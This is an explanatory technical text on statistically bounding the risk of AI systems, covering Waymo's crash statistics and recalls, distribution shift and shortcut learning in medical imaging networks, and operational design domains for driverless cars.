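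Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate can't be used to estimate theirs. Autoware is also a weak test of the accelerated method because it crashes often enough to measure without acceleration. At one crash per 332 miles, 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce about 100 crashes. Acceleration is needed for cars that crash less than once in a million miles, and for those cars an unrealistic detail in the simulation could cause more crashes than the car's real faults do.

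Waymo took a related approach to fatal crashes, reconstructing ones that happened in Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the human drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the reconstructions include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

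### Waymo's record

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive far enough to prove safety before release. That is still true, but Waymo has since driven most of the distance after release, with paying passengers. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

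| Crashes with | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer | 85% to 97% fewer |

Most of the counts are calculated from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says its cars avoided. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for Waymo's counts, assuming the human crash rate is known exactly. This assumption is reasonable because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's counts.

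Chance can't explain differences this large, so any serious doubt has to be about how Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo counts its own crashes from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires, and human drivers' crashes from police records. It raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that aren't reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

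The human benchmark also varies by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. It also excludes freeway driving for both its cars and human drivers, so the result applies only to surface streets.

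Koopman objected that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo has no similar comparison with sober drivers, because nobody records how many miles sober drivers drive.

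### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened on private property, had a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris, which left 736.

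Three researchers judged from the written account of each incident whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored the cost of the sensors, which a minor bump can break, and at least two researchers had to agree. They counted 22% of the incidents as reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that time. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. If random variation in the count of 64 crashes is the only source of uncertainty, the 95% interval for the reduction is 60% to 76%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

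The reduction varies widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts it at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but it had driven little there. If that rate came from four crashes, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 72% fewer crashes than human drivers to 166% more. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

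San Francisco is more puzzling, since Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The studies cover different years, and IIHS also counts crashes without injuries. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urbanized area, without giving more weight to the dense streets where Waymo's cars drive. That probably makes human drivers look safer than they are on those streets. For injury crashes in all cities together, the two analyses found similar reductions, 81% and 82%.

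They are not fully independent, however, because both use mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. No national rule requires companies to report it, and Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any other company. Overstated mileage could explain the whole difference in the IIHS study only if Waymo had inflated it about threefold, which seems very unlikely. The larger problem is that the public can't check the companies that publish nothing. IIHS also says that the reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because researchers can't keep reading every account by hand.

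### Deaths in 271 million miles

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. By March 2026 it had driven a little over 220 million miles. Even with no deaths in that distance, the upper limit on its death rate would have been 1.36 per 100 million miles, above the human average of 1.09. At 271.3 million miles, the limit falls to 1.10, almost exactly the human average.

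But Waymo's record may include deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the reports up to the end of 2024, when Waymo had driven only about 50 million miles. Since then, any fatal crash should be among the three with a serious injury or death, unless Waymo has yet to obtain the police report. The number of fatal crashes is therefore probably between zero and three, and the limit depends heavily on which it is:

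| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Rate per 100 million miles | Upper 95% limit | Miles at which the limit would reach 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 | 711 million |

The human average of 1.09 is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes freeways, motorcycles and rural roads, and it counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death and the miles of both cars. If one of the cars is Waymo's, Waymo's record includes the crash but only Waymo's miles. American crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so a fair benchmark could be as high as 1.9 per 100 million miles, though it is probably lower because many fatal crashes involve a single vehicle. With a benchmark of 1.9, Waymo could already show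 that it was no worse than human drivers if it had one fatal crash, but not if it had two.

The serious-injury figures give indirect evidence about deaths. If Waymo has 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, each of those crashes would have to be about 19 times as likely to kill as a human driver's for the death rates to match. At 85%, the low end of the interval, each would still have to be almost seven times as likely. That makes a death rate above the human average implausible on these streets, although the mileage alone can't rule it out.

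### After a software update

All of these calculations assume a single car with a fixed crash rate. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini writes that RAND's calculation assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo changes its software regularly and pools the miles from every release. It defends this as common practice, since researchers who study automatic emergency braking often pool data from several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries Waymo's service has prevented so far. Waymo relies on a separate evaluation of a new release before deploying it.

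Suppose a release drives 50 million miles before the next one replaces it. If nobody dies, the upper limit on its death rate is 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human average. If it has no crashes with serious injuries, the upper limit on their rate is 0.06 per million miles, which is 71% below Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21. One release's miles could therefore be enough to show a large reduction in serious-injury crashes, but they would be far too few to show anything useful about deaths.

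An analyst who applies older miles to a new release needs a reason to think the update did not make the car more dangerous. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extend their Bayesian method to include partial beliefs about how the failure rates before and after a change are related. A simpler calculation shows how confidence declines with each update. Suppose an analyst is 95% confident that the old version meets a target and 99% confident that an update made it no worse. The analyst can then be at least 94% confident in the new version. After ten such updates without further driving, that lower bound falls to 85%. The 99% has to come from tests of the update, such as simulations and replays of recorded drives, so the usefulness of the old miles depends on how reliable those tests are.

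Zhao and colleagues offer one argument for treating the crash rate as constant even when the learned software changes. If a simple backup system prevents most crashes and stays the same, the car's overall rate may hardly change. They call this a first approximation, because new software makes different mistakes and the backup may catch fewer of them.

After a fatal crash, the company will normally change the software, and it can then argue that the death no longer counts because the fault has been fixed. But if the change was large enough to make the death irrelevant, the miles driven on the old software may be irrelevant too. An analyst who drops the death but keeps those miles will overstate how safe the car is.

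## When the hospital changes: distribution shift in medical imaging

Hospitals often use a radiology network unchanged after it was developed somewhere else. For example, a developer may collect X-rays at one hospital, compute an upper bound on the network's error rate there, and then sell it to another hospital with older patients, different scanners and radiologists who word their reports differently.

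### Where the guarantee lapses

Call the distribution of cases at the first hospital the source, $S$, and the distribution at the second the target, $T$. Write $R_S(f)$ and $R_T(f)$ for the network's error rates at the two hospitals. Then

$$R_T(f) = R_S(f) + \left[R_T(f) - R_S(f)\right]$$

and a held-out test on cases from $S$ limits only the first term. If a network errs on 100 of 10,000 X-rays from the first hospital, the exact limit on $R_S(f)$ is 1.2%. That limit remains correct even if the network errs on 20% of patients at the second hospital. Testing a million more X-rays from the first hospital would pin down $R_S(f)$ almost exactly and reveal nothing about the difference in brackets. Bounds computed from training data have the same restriction, and so do the prediction sets described in a later section, which can lose their promised coverage on a new hospital's patients.

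### How two hospitals can differ

In covariate shift, the distribution of images $P(x)$ changes, but the probability $P(y \mid x)$ that a given image comes from a patient with the disease stays the same. For example, when a screening programme begins to invite younger women, more of its mammograms will show dense breast tissue. This is covariate shift if the probability of cancer given a particular mammogram has not changed.

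In prevalence shift, the share of patients with the disease, $P(y)$, changes, but the distribution of images within the diseased and healthy groups, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, a hospital might move a network that detects pneumonia from an inpatient ward, where a third of the patients have pneumonia, to an outpatient clinic, where one in a hundred does. By Bayes' rule, the same faint shadow on an X-ray is then less likely to be pneumonia, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes too.

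*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes two other ways the relation between image and disease can change. In manifestation shift, the disease looks different, as when tumours are larger in a country without screening. In annotation shift, people label the same image differently. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used X-rays from three hospital systems, and its labels include an example of annotation shift. Software labelled an X-ray from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the one used for the other hospitals' labels. Castro and colleagues warn that nobody can correct for either kind of shift without strong assumptions about how the hospitals differ.

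A new scanner changes how every patient's image looks, a change known as acquisition shift. Engineers can reduce the difference by standardising the images, but they need to know its cause. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that correcting for a change in disease prevalence when the cause is covariate shift may drastically worsen a model's results. Its method distinguishes prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of both, and worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. These categories leave out changes in labelling and in how the disease looks.

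### The same network at a lower prevalence

Suppose a pneumonia network has a sensitivity $s$ of 90% and a specificity $c$ of 90% wherever it is used. With prevalence $\pi$, the share of its alarms that are true is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

For 10,000 patients, this gives:

| Patients with pneumonia | True alarms | False alarms | Missed cases | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
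| 34% | 3,060 | 660 | 340 | 82% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 100 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 10 | 8% |

The network makes 1,000 errors in every row, so a guarantee that its error rate is at most 10% would hold in all three places. But a doctor could rely on most alarms in the first and very few in the last. If sensitivity and specificity differed from each other, the error rate would also vary between the three places.

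Prevalence shift is the most manageable of these changes. Separate limits on sensitivity and specificity still hold, as they do in a test set enriched with known cancers, and the hospital can then put its own prevalence into the formula. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* adds that sites differ in the prevalence of a disease's causes. If viral pneumonia is harder to see, a hospital with more of it may find that the model's sensitivity differs as well as the number of cases.

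In Zech and colleagues' data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network. For each test set, they chose a cut-off that caught 95% of the pneumonia cases. When the network trained at Mount Sinai flagged an X-ray as pneumonia, it was right 48% of the time at Mount Sinai but only 1.1% of the time in Indiana. The lower prevalence alone would have reduced this figure to about 1.7%. The rest of the drop occurred because specificity fell from 43% to 9%. However, Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so one or two difficult cases largely determined the cut-off there.

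### A bound with a term nobody can measure

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that allows the source and target to differ. For every network $f$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \Delta(S,T) + \lambda$$

The distance $\Delta$ compares how often two networks disagree at the source and at the target, and takes the largest difference over all pairs in $\mathcal{H}$. The last term is the combined error of the single network that does best on both hospitals together:

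$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\left[R_S(h) + R_T(h)\right]$$

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be that best network.

1. If $f$ is wrong on a target case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R_T(f)$ is at most $R_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement at the target.
2. By the definition of $\Delta$, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement at the source plus $\Delta$.
3. When they disagree at the source, at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most $R_S(f) + R_S(h^*)$. Adding the pieces gives the bound.

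Computing $\Delta$ requires images from both hospitals but no diagnoses. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart, because a more accurate classifier indicates a larger distance. This measures a simpler distance than the one in the bound. *Multi-Domain Adversarial Learning* (2019) notes that the distance in the bound is hard to estimate, and that Ben-David's group used the simpler one in their own experiments.

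For deep networks the distance alone can make the bound useless. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise the hospital system, and it correctly identified 99.95% of X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Suppose $\mathcal{H}$ contains a version of this network that answers "yes" when it identifies an image as NIH and "no" otherwise, and another network that always answers "no". The two disagree on almost every NIH image and almost no Mount Sinai image, so $\Delta$ is at least about 0.999. Estimating $\Delta$ from a sample also adds a margin that grows with the VC dimension. If that dimension is about 7 million, the number of parameters in Zech's networks, the margin falls below 1 only with more than 5 billion images from each hospital.

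A particular pneumonia network may still work when the distance is large, because it could ignore whatever distinguishes the hospitals, but the bound also has to cover networks that use those differences.

Even if two hospitals' images were indistinguishable, $\lambda$ would still be unknown, because computing $R_T(h)$ requires diagnoses from the target hospital. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, give an extreme example in which each case is a point on a line. Source cases, all healthy, alternate with target cases, all diseased. Simple cut-off rules can hardly distinguish the two sets, and covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both. Yet a rule that learns from the source to answer "healthy" everywhere is wrong on every target case. They prove that no algorithm without target labels can be guaranteed to succeed if covariate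 shift and a small distance are the only assumptions.

Some methods retrain a network so that its internal features look alike for both hospitals. This can reduce the distance, but *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that it may not be enough when no single model does well on both. A developer can assume that $\lambda$ is small because radiologists can read X-rays from both places, but this assumption rests on medical judgement rather than measurement. If the hospital obtains enough diagnoses to bound $\lambda$, it no longer needs the theorem, because it can test the network on those same cases and apply the binomial bound directly to $R_T(f)$.

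### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues compared networks on 158,323 chest X-rays using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on a cut-off, and a pure change of prevalence leaves it unaltered. The table shows their results, with 95% intervals:

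| Trained on | Internal test | Other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |
| Both | 0.931 (0.927–0.936) | – | 0.815 (0.745–0.885) |

External validation tests a model on patients from institutions that supplied none of its training data. It gave a significantly lower AUC in three of the five comparisons. The other two were in Indiana, where 39 cases were too few to rule out a substantial drop.

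The network trained on data from both hospitals appears far better than the others, but its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's. Its advantage came from comparisons between patients from different hospitals. Pneumonia was almost 30 times as common in the Mount Sinai data, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about their lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

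To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, 5% of whom had pneumonia. When prevalence was the same at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. A developer who chose between these two networks by their internal results would have picked the one that did worse in Indiana.

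### Shortcuts

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network bases its answer on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. In Zech's X-rays, one such clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. The network could still have identified the hospital without the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to do so.

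The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more severe case. Developers needed X-rays quickly and often took the positive ones from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a data set from 112,120 negative NIH images and 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did well on held-out images from the same source and poorly on the other data.

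They then altered images to find out which features the network relied on. They swapped the left-right markers between one COVID-positive patient's X-ray and one negative patient's. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative patient and fell about 280-fold for the positive patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the odds about 700-fold.

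External validation can miss a shortcut that works at both the training hospitals and the new ones. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, and either may be associated with COVID-19 in both data sets. They conclude that developers should have to explain what a network relies on before hospitals use it. Such explanations can help testers decide what to test, but they do not show how often the network will be wrong.

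Even a shortcut that works in every hospital can fail for the patients who most need a diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It would then miss patients in an emergency department who haven't been treated yet.

### Equal test scores, different networks

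D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained on the same data don't always fail in the same way elsewhere, so the training data alone may not explain a poor result. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns may depend on the random numbers that set the initial parameters.

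Researchers trained 50 copies of an image network on ordinary photographs, changing only the random seed. On standard test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A generalization bound computed from held-out standard images would have been nearly the same for all 50 copies, so it could not have identified the ones that were more accurate on pixelated images.

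They also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUC varied more between networks on these 287 images than on the 3,712 standard test images, by more than the difference in sample size would readily explain ($p = 0.007$). Two networks' predicted probabilities were about equally reliable on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly in reliability on the new one.

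Their evidence on skin disease is weaker. They found that the accuracy of ten networks varied more than expected for one skin type ($p = 0.03$), but they examined four types and describe the analysis as exploratory. The eye and photograph results still show that an external validation applies only to the particular network tested. If a company retrains that network, even on the same data, the new version may do worse on images from an unfamiliar camera while its internal test score stays the same.

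### More recent tests

Newer studies still find that performance depends on the site. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) compared several models on cases from Duke University, Emory University and the company iCAD. All of them did worse when the institution changed, which suggests that the cause was the data rather than one model's design. The test sets were small and had very different proportions of malignant cases, with 36 of 78 at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 at iCAD. The two benign cases at iCAD are too few for a useful estimate of specificity.

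Commercial products have undergone larger tests. In the Swiss mammography study by Blum and colleagues, the network detected about 90% of the cancers imaged on Siemens and GE machines but 84% of all 130. If both figures use the same cut-off, it detected only 23 of the 35 cancers imaged on other machines, or 66%, with an exact confidence interval of about 48% to 81%. The mix of patients also matters. Ambinder and colleagues found more false alarms in patients who had had breast surgery, so a clinic that follows many such patients should expect more false alarms than the overall specificity suggests.

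Pretraining on very large image collections helps but does not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues tested a network pretrained on about 300 million photographs. It was 52.0% accurate on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 25.9% for the smaller network. This was still 34 percentage points below its accuracy on the standard test. Because these results are for photographs, a hospital can't assume that a medical network would gain as much.

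External validation requires test images that were not in the training data. This is hard to ensure for general-purpose models that read scans as well as text, because training data drawn from much of the internet may include any public collection, such as the NIH's. Unless the developer discloses the training data, a hospital's own unpublished scans make a safer test.

### Groups that nobody recorded

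A network can fail at a new hospital because more of the patients there are of a kind the network always handled badly. If it misses every cancer in one group of patients and finds all the others, its sensitivity is correctly measured as 90% at a hospital where that group accounts for 10% of cancers, but is only 70% at a hospital where the group accounts for 30%.

Researchers can look for such a group by calculating its results separately, but often nobody has recorded who belongs to it. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found that performance dropped considerably for patients with other illnesses and for lower-quality images. It warns that clinical tests may not routinely record either, so a hospital could receive many more such patients or images without anyone noticing the effect on the network's performance.

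A network may also exploit differences between departments within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and one make stored its images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues' network identified the correct department for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a network could use the scanner type as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers found the difference only when they looked through the images by hand, and for this reason they doubt that training a separate network for each hospital would fully solve the problem.

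### Testing locally instead

Arguably, a hospital only needs to know how the network performs on its own patients, which it can find out by testing a sample of them, rather than a guarantee for all hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues likewise call for testing in the setting where doctors will use a network. A local test is the best answer to the problem of $\lambda$ because it measures $R_T(f)$ without assuming anything about the distance between hospitals.

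As with any held-out test, it is hard to collect enough diseased patients. Zech and colleagues' 3,807 X-rays from Indiana would be a large local test, but they included only 39 cases, so the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 86.5% to 99.9%. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year might see 30 cancers, so it would need more than three years to collect 100.

Hospitals also have to keep checking, because their patients and equipment change after the test. Software can compare new images with old ones without waiting for diagnoses, and it would quickly detect a scanner with reversed colours. But it may also raise an alarm over a harmless change, and it can't detect a change in how images relate to disease if the images look the same as before.

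Checking diagnoses detects such changes, but slowly. Suppose the network's sensitivity at that clinic falls from 90% to 70%. With 30 cancers a year, its expected misses rise from 3 to 9. If the clinic investigates whenever the network misses 7 or more in a year, it will investigate in about 3% of years if sensitivity is still 90%, and in 84% if it has fallen to 70%. Even when the drop triggers an investigation, the clinic learns of the problem only after a year of missed cancers, plus the time interval cancers take to appear. A second reader may have caught some of the cancers the network missed, which is why the trials discussed later measure the whole screening process.

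Clinics with the same scanner could pool their cases to reach a useful number sooner. They would have to assume that their patients are alike, and they could check this only roughly because each clinic has few cancer cases.

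## When the road changes: conditions outside a car's experience

A hospital can test a network on a sample of its own patients, and an operator of driverless cars can test on its own streets, but those streets change from day to day as crews close lanes and police officers direct traffic at junctions. Operators therefore restrict where and when their cars drive, and collect evidence about driving within those limits.

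### The operational design domain

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. A Level 4 system does all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only in particular areas or conditions, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States.

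The domain specifies the conditions to which the evidence for a guarantee applies, such as surface streets for Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes. It does not specify how often each condition occurs, so it does not fully define a distribution. If a car crashes more often in rain, its crash rate will rise in a wet month even if it never leaves its domain.

An operator can also narrow the domain in which its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove into it. As an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles, Waymo "modified the approved scope of operation", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This was meant to help the cars avoid floods but did not make them better at handling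 them. Narrowing the domain works only if the car or its operator can tell when conditions fall outside it. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### A low average with a dangerous exception

The overall error rate is an average over conditions. If a share $w_k$ of the driving takes place in condition $k$, and the error rate there is $R_k$, then

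$$R = \sum_k w_k R_k$$

A very large $R_k$ can have little effect on the overall risk when $w_k$ is very small. Waymo reports 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, where it estimates that human drivers would have had 1,024. Suppose the cars had also met some hazard once every 100,000 miles, or about 2,700 times, and had an injury crash in 1% of these encounters, compared with 0.01% for human drivers. That would add 27 crashes and lower the reduction from 82% to 79%. The cars would still look much safer than human drivers overall, despite being 100 times as dangerous in this situation, and the 3-point drop is about as large as the statistical uncertainty in the estimated reduction.

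Bounding $R_k$ itself requires counting encounters with the hazard instead of miles. By the rule of three, 2,700 encounters without a failure give an upper limit of 0.11%. If the hazard arises only once in 10 million miles, the same fleet has encountered it 27 times, and the upper limit is 10.5% even with no failures.

Many dangerous errors also cause no crash, so they never enter a crash rate. The next two cases are mostly of this kind.

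### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it and along its side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had likely already happened.

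By then Waymo had noticed an increase itself. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its engineers identified the behaviour in October, and it installed a software fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had been keeping its own count of violations. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to Waymo on 24 November, Topka (2025) cites 19 documented violations and asks whether Waymo had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. The Robot Report adds that five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

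Waymo declined to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. It listed 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

The citations look rare per mile but fairly common per school bus encounter. Over those seven weeks the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles, so it received less than one citation per million miles. Waymo's chief safety officer said that the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026). If that meant 2,000 a week, there was one citation for every 1,200 encounters. The true rate of illegal passing was probably higher, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and some of the encounters may have been with buses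 that had not stopped.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report omits the figures, so outsiders can't use it to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

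On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether a remedy had worked. The agency states that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that the total count is not public and that a query is not a finding of fault.

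The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while the following year had perhaps 40 school weeks. If the count covers that whole year and 60 of every 100 incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate fell by about two thirds. The rate per mile fell further, because Waymo roughly doubled its weekly mileage. But a complete fix should have brought the incidents close to zero, so either this one missed some situations or the later incidents had other causes, such as the assistant's wrong answer.

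*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026. Over roughly 20 school weeks, that puts the upper 95% limit on the citation rate at 0.15 a week, compared with 1.7 a week in the autumn of 2025. This is fairly strong evidence of improvement, assuming that police and school districts were equally likely to issue citations in both periods.

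### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Baron, covering the launch in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reports that the company's executives expected different rare cases on freeways, including construction and police activity, and more severe collisions because of the higher speeds.

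NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry by a Waymo car into a closed construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April, when cars drove past signs that closed a ramp. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The remedy improved how the software recognises construction zones, gave those zones more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

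The 13 entries fell on three days. The cars run the same software and presumably met the same few closures, so the entries are closer to three or four independent failures. Similarly, a thousand uneventful trips past one closure are little evidence of how the cars will handle the next one. A fleet could drive for months without an entry until a crew set out its cones in an unfamiliar way.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight more closed-lane incidents after the recall, between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one, on 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

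On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones, and said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action. The order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. Waymo then stopped its freeway service in other states. On 19 November it filed another recall, this time for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It had no final remedy, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

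Waymo answers that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury. Even if the 11 autumn incidents were independent, having no collisions among them would only show that at most 24% of entries end in one, which is little reassurance for a road crew. The company also points to its overall record, which Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) partly supports. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The falling rate and the DMV's objection can both be correct, because Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, and even a comparison that included them would give closed lanes almost no weight.

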